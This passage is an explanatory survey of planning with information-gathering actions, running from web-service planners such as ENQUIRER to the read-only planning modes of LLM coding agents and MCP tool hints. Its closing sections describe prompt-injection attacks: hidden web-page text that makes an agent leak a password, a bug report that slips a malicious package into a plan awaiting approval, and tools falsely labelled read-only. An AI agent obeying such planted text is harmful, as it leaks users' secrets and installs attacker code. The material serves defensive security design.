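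Kuter and colleagues use the example of delivering a box from the University of Maryland to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One method is to drive it there by car. Another is to reserve a truck between two delivery centres, take the box to the first, drive the truck to the second, and deliver the box from there. While a service looks up routes for the car, ENQUIRER can plan the delivery by truck.

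All the queries concern the world as it was before planning began. When an answer arrives, the Query Manager adds it to the simulated states, except where a simulated action has already made that fact false. In the example with one remaining seat, if a plan has already used the seat, a late answer that it was free at the start would not make it available again in that plan. ENQUIRER can therefore simulate changes to facts it has looked up, which McIlraith and Son's assumption ruled out. It still assumes that nobody else changes those facts during planning.

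Kuter and colleagues prove that ENQUIRER is sound and complete under their assumptions. They also prove that additional information never removes a solution or makes the shortest plan longer. For a simplified kind of problem, they estimate the probability *ρ* of finding a plan of depth *d*:

*ρ*₀ = 1,

*ρ*_d = (1 − *c*)(*pq*)ᵏ + *c*[1 − (1 − *γ*_d)ᵐ], where *γ*_d = (*pq*)ᵏ*ρ*_{d−1}.

Here *c* is the probability that a task needs splitting, *p* is the probability that a given fact is true, and *q* is the probability that the planner can find out whether the fact is true. Each method has *k* preconditions, and *m* methods are available for a task that needs splitting. The factor (*pq*)ᵏ is the probability that all *k* preconditions are true and the planner can establish this. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *m* methods works.

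With *c* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9, *k* = 2, *m* = 3 and *d* = 1, the probability is about 0.90 if the planner can look up every fact (*q* = 1). If it can look up only half of them, the probability falls to 0.35. With a single method instead of three, it would be 0.20, so alternative methods partly make up for missing information.

### The ENQUIRER experiments

The first experiment tested how much information ENQUIRER needed. Kuter and colleagues created 100 random problems about a delivery company that had to ask its branches about packages and vehicles. For each problem, they varied the share of facts available to the planner from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The planner had some of these facts at the start and could get the rest from web services, with the split chosen at random. The success rate rose with the share of facts available, and ENQUIRER solved every problem once it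 reached 60%. An agent may therefore be able to skip many queries, although the threshold depends on how many alternatives the delivery problems offered.

The second experiment compared four strategies for waiting for an answer. The task came from a scenario in which two people arrange their mother's medical appointments around their own schedules. Kuter and colleagues ran each strategy ten times on each of 11 random problems. A simulator generated response times of up to one second.

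One strategy stopped all planning until the latest answer arrived. It was the slowest on most problems but found the plans that best matched the users' preferences, because it always tried the methods in order of preference. A second strategy returned to the most recent query that had an answer. It was usually the fastest but often settled for a less desirable plan. A third returned to the oldest query that had an answer. The fourth looked for plans that did not depend on the missing answers and was the fastest on a problem with only 48 solutions.

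An agent that does not wait may save time but give the user a worse set of appointments. The experiments measured planning time and whether the agent found a plan, but did not include cases where someone else took an appointment after the agent had looked it up.

### Answers with an expiry time

Au, Kuter and Nau, in *Web Service Composition with Volatile Information*, deal with answers that go out of date. They assume that each answer comes with a period during which it is certain to remain valid. If the agent sends a query at time *t*, the reply takes *t*_lag to arrive, and the answer is valid for *t*_valid, then it expires at

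*t* + *t*_lag + *t*_valid.

They call a plan *T*-correct if it is certain to remain correct for at least *T* after the planner returns it. For the agent to book Marielle's trip safely, *T* would have to be at least as long as it takes to make all the purchases. The planner could then return a plan only if every query answer the plan relied on would stay valid for at least that long.

Au and colleagues modified an existing SHOP2-based planner in two ways. The simpler method wrapped the planner in a separate program that paused all planning while it repeated expired queries. The other changed the planner's search so it could work on other plans in the meantime. They tested both methods on seven delivery problems and eight problems about reserving computers, with one to nine unknown facts, and ran each problem 50 times for each number of unknowns. Replies took 0.5 to 2.5 seconds to arrive, and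 the answers expired 0.5 to 2.5 seconds later.

With seven unknowns, the best version that could work on other plans ran about 50 times as fast as the best version that paused. The faster version kept using expired answers during the search and repeated the queries only after finding a possible solution. But every version's running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of unknowns, because all the answers had to be valid at once.

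Lag and validity had the same range in these tests, so by a rough calculation, an agent that repeats each query as soon as its answer expires has a valid answer to any given query about half the time. If the seven answers expire independently, all of them are valid together only (1/2)⁷ of the time, or less than 1%. Longer validity periods helped a great deal. Au and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations the planner may never hold all the answers it needs at the same time.

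Some services do guarantee their answers. Au and colleagues mention hotels that hold a room without charge until 6 p.m. on the day of arrival, and a university concert hall whose website holds selected seats for several minutes. Such guarantees would protect Marielle from a sold-out flight, but nobody else could buy a seat while the agent was holding it.

### Deciding which services only provide information

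Kuter and colleagues define an information-providing service as one that returns information about the initial state and does not alter the world. ENQUIRER cannot check whether a service meets this definition, so, like the softbots' planners, it relies on a written description, in this case of the service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. In McIlraith and Son's system, the programmer who gives an action a rule for calling an outside program decides whether that action counts as information-providing.

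The seat hold shows how hard it can be to choose a label. It gives the traveller a reliable answer for free, but it also stops the theatre from selling the seat. Holding one seat for a few minutes does little harm, though a planner that compares 40 possible evenings might hold a seat on each. The label needs to reflect the number of calls as well as the effect of a single call.

Queries that charge a fee raise a similar problem. Neither McIlraith and Son's interpreter nor ENQUIRER's published algorithm takes the price of a query into account. ENQUIRER calls every available service that can answer a question. If five credit agencies each charge $10 for a report, one question costs $50, and the planner may then abandon the plan that needed the answer. The group's extension for "eager" planning lets ENQUIRER continue as soon as the first answer arrives, but it still calls all five agencies.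 A programmer could set a budget for queries, or treat paid queries as purchases and simulate them. But a simulated report contains no information, so the planner would have to guess its contents or leave that part of the plan unfinished.

Other queries disclose information that the agent cannot withdraw. An agent that asks ten clinics about eye treatment for a named patient has told all ten about her condition, even if the family books only one of them. This is true even though the queries don't change her appointments. It would be safer to ask for free appointment times without giving a name, and send the patient's details only with the final booking.

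The label "information-providing" works best for free, anonymous lookups that place nothing on hold. For other queries, the designer has to decide whether the answer justifies the fee, loss of anonymity or hold before knowing whether the plan will use the answer.

### Goals that require a change before the agent can look

The first part of the persistence assumption excludes any service that the agent can consult only after changing the world. Martínez and Lespérance (2004), in *Web Service Composition as a Planning Task*, give the example of a website that requires users to register or log in before they can browse. Registering changes the world because it creates an account. If the interpreter only simulates the registration, it cannot see the site's listings.

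A user can work around this by registering before the agent starts, if they know which sites it will need. XII avoided the problem by letting its agent make such preparatory changes, including `chmod`, during planning.

Martínez and Lespérance instead use a planner, PKS, to write a conditional plan before the agent runs anything. PKS records what the agent will know after each action, including facts whose values it will learn only during execution. A plan can therefore include a login, then a search, then a branch for each result. They tested this on flight bookings with four basic actions: find a flight, check for seats, check the price, and book.

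They acknowledge that the search is likely to be large, the usual drawback of contingent planning. Suppose a traveller will accept any airline within budget. For each airline, the agent either books or finds no flight, no seat or too high a price. A plan that tries five airlines in turn and lists every outcome separately has 364 branches.

Sometimes the information does not exist until the agent acts. Booking an airport shuttle may require a flight booking reference, which the airline issues only after the flight is purchased. The planner can leave a placeholder for the reference, much as XII did for the file names from `ls`, and fill it in when the agent runs the plan. This works because the reference does not affect any later choice.

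A visa application is harder, because the decision determines whether the traveller should buy a ticket. The planner can't learn the decision in advance by running a query or simulating the application. It can write one branch for approval and another for refusal. But if the embassy might also ask for further documents that nobody can list beforehand, the agent has to submit the application and plan the rest when it gets a reply.

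Planners that simulate every change while planning cannot execute part of a plan before generating the rest. Au and colleagues note that their planners run no world-altering services during planning, and they list this kind of partial execution as future work. *Automated composition web services using AI planning techniques* argues that combining web services requires an agent to interleave planning with execution, because the agent discovers both facts and usable services along the way.

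## Read-only planning in language-model coding agents

While a plan was incomplete, web-service planners such as ENQUIRER ran only queries and simulated all other actions. Most agents built on large language models start without this limit. The model chooses one tool call, such as reading a file or running a shell command. A program around the model runs the call and adds the output to the conversation, and the model chooses the next call. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) described this pattern, with a model alternating between written reasoning and actions.

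A language-model coding agent acts without a complete plan from its first call. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes one that by default "begins implementing immediately", reading and editing files and running tests until it finishes the task.

XII also executed steps early, but it kept a record of its unmet goals and of the conditions each step relied on. A language-model agent may have no plan beyond the text it has written so far. If a user asks it to compress draft.ps and print whichever paper a colleague's note recommends, the model may well read the note before compressing the file, but nothing in the agent's loop requires it to.

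Many coding agents, which read and edit the files of a software project, now have a planning mode. In this mode, the agent can read and search, but it is not supposed to edit the project until the user has approved its written plan.

### What three planning modes allow

Three widely used coding agents draw the line in different places, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Google's *Plan Mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

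| | Claude Code, plan mode | Gemini CLI, plan mode | Codex CLI, Read Only setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| Date of the documentation | September 2026 | November 2026 | May 2026 |
| Edits to files | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Blocked, except for the agent's own plan files | Need the user's approval |
| Shell commands | A built-in read-only set runs freely; a second model or the user decides on the rest | Not available unless the user adds a rule | Need the user's approval |
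| What enforces the limit | The program's permission system | A policy engine, which checks each tool call against written rules | The operating system |

The second model in Claude Code is a classifier that reviews commands before they run. It reviews planning commands if "auto mode" is available and the user has left a setting at its default. Otherwise, the program asks the user about any command outside the read-only set. From version 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, it asked about all such commands even when the classifier was available, so an update can change what an agent may run during planning.

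Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text. The classifier can therefore allow a command that writes to a file. The softbots' "observe" label, by contrast, depended on whether a command changed anything.

By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Taken literally, this rule does not protect files that a colleague saves later, and Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraint had the same gap. A separate default in Claude Code covers some resources the agent did not create.

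Claude Code's read-only limit appeared weaker in December 2025. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a programmer's account of examining the product that month, reports that the tools for writing files were still available during planning. The program injected a prompt with the words "MUST NOT make any edits" and repeated reminders that the agent was in read-only mode, but apparently did nothing else to enforce the limit. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing edits as blocked.

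The two accounts may partly agree, because Anthropic makes an exception for sessions in which the user could switch off all permission checks. In those sessions, plan mode does not block edits, and planning commands trigger neither the classifier nor a prompt. The programmer usually worked with all permissions granted and may have been looking at such a session.

Google added plan mode to Gemini CLI in March 2026. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, say the mode limits the agent to a subset of its tools. The agent can list, search and read files, search the web, and ask the user questions. The only files it can write are Markdown files in a folder for plans.

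Users can widen these limits unintentionally. Permanent approval of a tool in plan mode applies in every mode, although approval given in another mode does not carry over to plan mode. A written rule that names no mode also applies during planning. Google's example is `npm test`, which runs a project's tests and which a user may want to allow while the agent is coding but not while it is planning.

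When a script runs Gemini CLI with no user present, the policy engine automatically approves entering and leaving plan mode. The agent then carries out its plan in a mode that runs tools without asking for approval. It still reads before it writes, but nobody checks the plan before the agent carries it out.

Codex has separate commands for planning and permissions. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists `/plan`, which asks for a plan before implementation, and `/permissions`, which can switch the agent to Read Only. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, explains that in plan mode the agent may read files, search and ask questions, but does not modify files or run commands that change things until the user approves. OpenAI advises users who want to plan without making changes to switch to Read Only, which the operating system enforces.

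Enforcement by the operating system has a major advantage over the softbots' labels, because it does not depend on a correct description of the command. If a command believed to be harmless tries to change a file, the operating system refuses the write and the agent gets an error message. A softbot with a wrong "observe" label on a command got no warning. However, the operating system can only protect the user's own machine, and a request to a remote service can delete data there without touching a local file. OpenAI turns off network access by default, which greatly reduces this risk for shell commands.

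Other developers disagree about which tools are safe to use during planning. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode that blocks terminal commands but allows every tool the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside programs. The planning agent that AWS documents for its product Kiro allows read-only shell commands but no MCP tools. Only Kiro's rule protects the user if a connected tool can delete database records. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, rejects any call that is neither read-only nor on a short list of exceptions, and tells the agent why. It also requires a person to confirm the end of planning.

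### Commands that can both read and write

XII's LS operator always sent the same text, `ls -a`, to the shell, so a programmer could check it once and label its effects. A language model writes each command itself, so a read-only list has to cover commands nobody has seen before.

The name of a program is often not enough to tell whether a command only reads. `find . -name '*.tmp'` lists temporary files, but adding `-delete` to the end removes them. `git diff` prints the changes to a project, but with `--output` it writes them to a file and replaces any existing contents. Under one of its settings, Codex automatically runs only known-safe reading commands, and OpenAI mentions Git's output flags among the things that need approval. Google's documentation suggests a rule that allows any command beginning with `git status` or `git diff` during planning. If such a rule checks only the beginning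 of a command, it could also allow `git diff --output`.

Developers are still finding cases like these. The `which` command shows where a program is installed, and in November 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask before running it with any flag outside a set used for lookup and display (Anthropic, 2026).

Coding agents also face the softbots' difficulty with `ls` and `chmod`, since some facts are available only after a change. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent would learn most by running the test, but this may write temporary files or fill a test database. A strict read-only mode forbids running the test, so the agent has to plan the repair from the source code alone. Gemini CLI is this strict by default. In Claude Code, the classifier or the user decides whether to allow the test, based on whether its side effects matter.

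In Claude Code, the plan is a text file with no formal preconditions or causal links. No algorithm can check whether one step interferes with another, so planning mode does not produce a complete plan in UCPOP's sense. After the user approves the plan, the agent goes back to choosing one tool call at a time. Approval changes the agent's permissions for the rest of the session. If the user picks "Yes, and use auto mode", the classifier reviews the later steps in the user's place. One approval in Claude Code may therefore cover dozens of edits, whereas Stone and Veloso's extended PRODIGY prompted the user about every step.

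### Tool hints that the agent may not be able to trust

The Model Context Protocol has its own version of the softbots' labels. Since March 2025, its specification has let the publisher of a tool attach four hints to it, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recounts:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
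| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something instead of only adding to it? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

A client, the program that connects an agent to its tools, should assume by default that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. In the softbots' languages, by contrast, if a programmer left an effect out of an operator, the planner assumed that it did not happen.

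The third hint, `idempotentHint`, would help prevent the duplicate printouts that PUCCINI's softbot risked with `lpr`, because a client could avoid automatic retries if the hint was accurate. The fourth, `openWorldHint`, is unrelated to the softbots' open-world assumption about missing facts, despite its name.

UWL labelled each effect separately, whereas an MCP hint applies to the whole tool and does not identify what changes. MCP also has no hint for whether a change can be undone. A publisher could reasonably mark an email-sending tool as non-destructive because sending an email only adds something, even though the sender cannot take the message back.

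The greater difference is who writes the labels. The Washington programmers described commands for their own softbot and had every reason to be accurate. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, and a dishonest publisher can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

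The designers debated whether hints were worth having if clients could not trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked what a client could do with such a hint. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The compromise leaves each client to decide how much weight to give the hints.

Clients differ in how far they trust these labels. Codex always asks for approval when a tool carries a destructive hint, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This makes sense because a publisher gains nothing by falsely calling a tool dangerous. Gemini CLI normally asks the user before it runs a read-only MCP tool during planning, but Google gives an example rule that approves every such tool from every server. A user who copies the rule trusts the read-only labels from every server they have installed, which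 suits a company's internal tools better than servers collected from the internet.

According to the blog, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions. Many servers provide no hints. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, and about 17% of its users turn it on. The blog recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. It also says that an interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether to determine some labels when a tool runs. This could help with commands such as `find`, whose effect depends on the flags.

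### Making the next call before the model has chosen it

While a planning mode delays some calls, speculative execution runs others before the agent has decided to make them. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a faster model to guess the next action while the main model is still working. If the main model chooses the same action, the result is already on its way; otherwise, the agent discards the guess. They tested this in games, online shopping and web search, and report that the faster model predicted the next action correctly up to 55% of the time.

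A constructed example shows the possible gain. Suppose the main model needs five seconds to choose a call and the call takes three, for a total of eight. The faster model makes its guess in one second, so a correctly guessed call finishes within the main model's five seconds. At the best accuracy that Ye and colleagues report, the average time for a step is

0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 8 = 6.35 seconds,

a saving of about a fifth.

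At that rate, 45% of the early calls are wrong guesses. If the calls only list directories, these guesses waste some computing time, but if they delete files, nearly half of the deletions hit the wrong target or come at the wrong moment. Ye and colleagues call their method lossless, meaning that guessing doesn't change the outcome. This holds only if discarded calls have no effect on the world or the agent can completely reverse their effects. They also tried the idea on an operating system, and describe that version as a "lossy" extension.

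A speculative agent depends even more on accurate tool labels than a planning mode does. In a planning mode, the model at least makes each call for a reason, but a speculative agent can run a mislabelled tool because a weaker model wrongly guessed that the main model would call it. A user who approves calls one at a time would also be asked about actions that the main model may never request.

Reading early also gives the answer longer to go out of date. Au and colleagues dealt with this by giving each answer an expiry time. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) added a similar field to several kinds of response, including the contents of a resource, that helps a client decide how long to keep a stored copy. The field only guides caching, so another program may still change the resource before the time is up. The information behind an ordinary plan can also go out of date if the plan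 waits an hour for the user's approval.

### When reading steers the plan

The case for looking first depends on the assumption that looking cannot make matters worse. Genesereth and Nourbakhsh's subset argument supports this assumption for an agent that treats an observation purely as a fact about the world. XII was such an agent. Its `ls-sense` function turned a listing into names and paths, so XII would treat "delete-everything" as a file name, not an instruction. A language model receives the text itself and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those that somebody has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

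The programmer Simon Willison warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

An agent in a planning mode can have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Suppose it is planning a bug fix and reads a configuration file that contains a password. It then opens a web page whose hidden instructions tell it to request an address on the attacker's site with the password in it. If it complies, the attacker gets the password even though the agent has only read things and left the project unchanged. Gemini CLI reduces this risk by asking the user before it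 fetches a page. Codex by default searches a stored index of web pages instead of live ones, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

Hidden text can also cause harm later, through the plan. A stranger might file a bug report claiming that the fix requires a software package the stranger controls. The agent follows every read-only rule, writes "install the package" into its plan, and presents the plan for approval. To a hurried user, this looks like an ordinary step. Once the user approves it, the agent installs the package with the wider permissions of the implementation phase. Claude Code's classifier checks for actions that seem to come from hostile content, but Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

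*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes a defence that reverses the order of read-only planning, in which the agent reads before it plans. In this plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it sees anything an outsider could have written. If a user asks an agent to mail today's appointments to Anna, the list is "read the calendar, then send a message to Anna". A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the message, so Anna may receive false information.

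The name "plan-then-execute" can be confusing, because a coding agent's planning mode also plans before it executes. In planning mode, the agent reads before it writes the plan, whereas under the plan-then-execute pattern it reads afterward.

### Plans fixed before the agent has looked

The reply to this defence is the reason softbots interleaved planning and execution. A model that has not seen a project cannot list the edits that will repair it, because it does not know which file contains the fault. Tane, a programmer who has Claude write a research report before any plan, regards mistaken research as the most damaging failure in AI-assisted coding: "If the research is wrong, the plan will be wrong". A plan made without research relies on guesses about every file.

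Some requests can be planned without looking first. "List /papers, then print each file in the listing" is a fixed plan even though the file names are unknown. The XII planner could similarly plan an `ls` step with run-time variables for its results. A fixed plan works as long as the missing facts only fill in details. When they determine what the agent should do next, the model has to either do contingent planning, with the extra work of writing a branch for each possibility, or wait until it has looked.

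A designer could instead separate what the agent reads by who might have written it. The agent would read the user's own files, fix its plan, and only then open outside material, which could supply details but not add steps. The protocol's blog discusses a related idea, in which a client treats a session as contaminated once a tool has returned untrusted content and requires more approvals from then on. Both schemes depend on telling trusted text from untrusted text, which is hard in a software project because the user's own folders usually contain libraries, documentation and examples written by people the user doesn't know.
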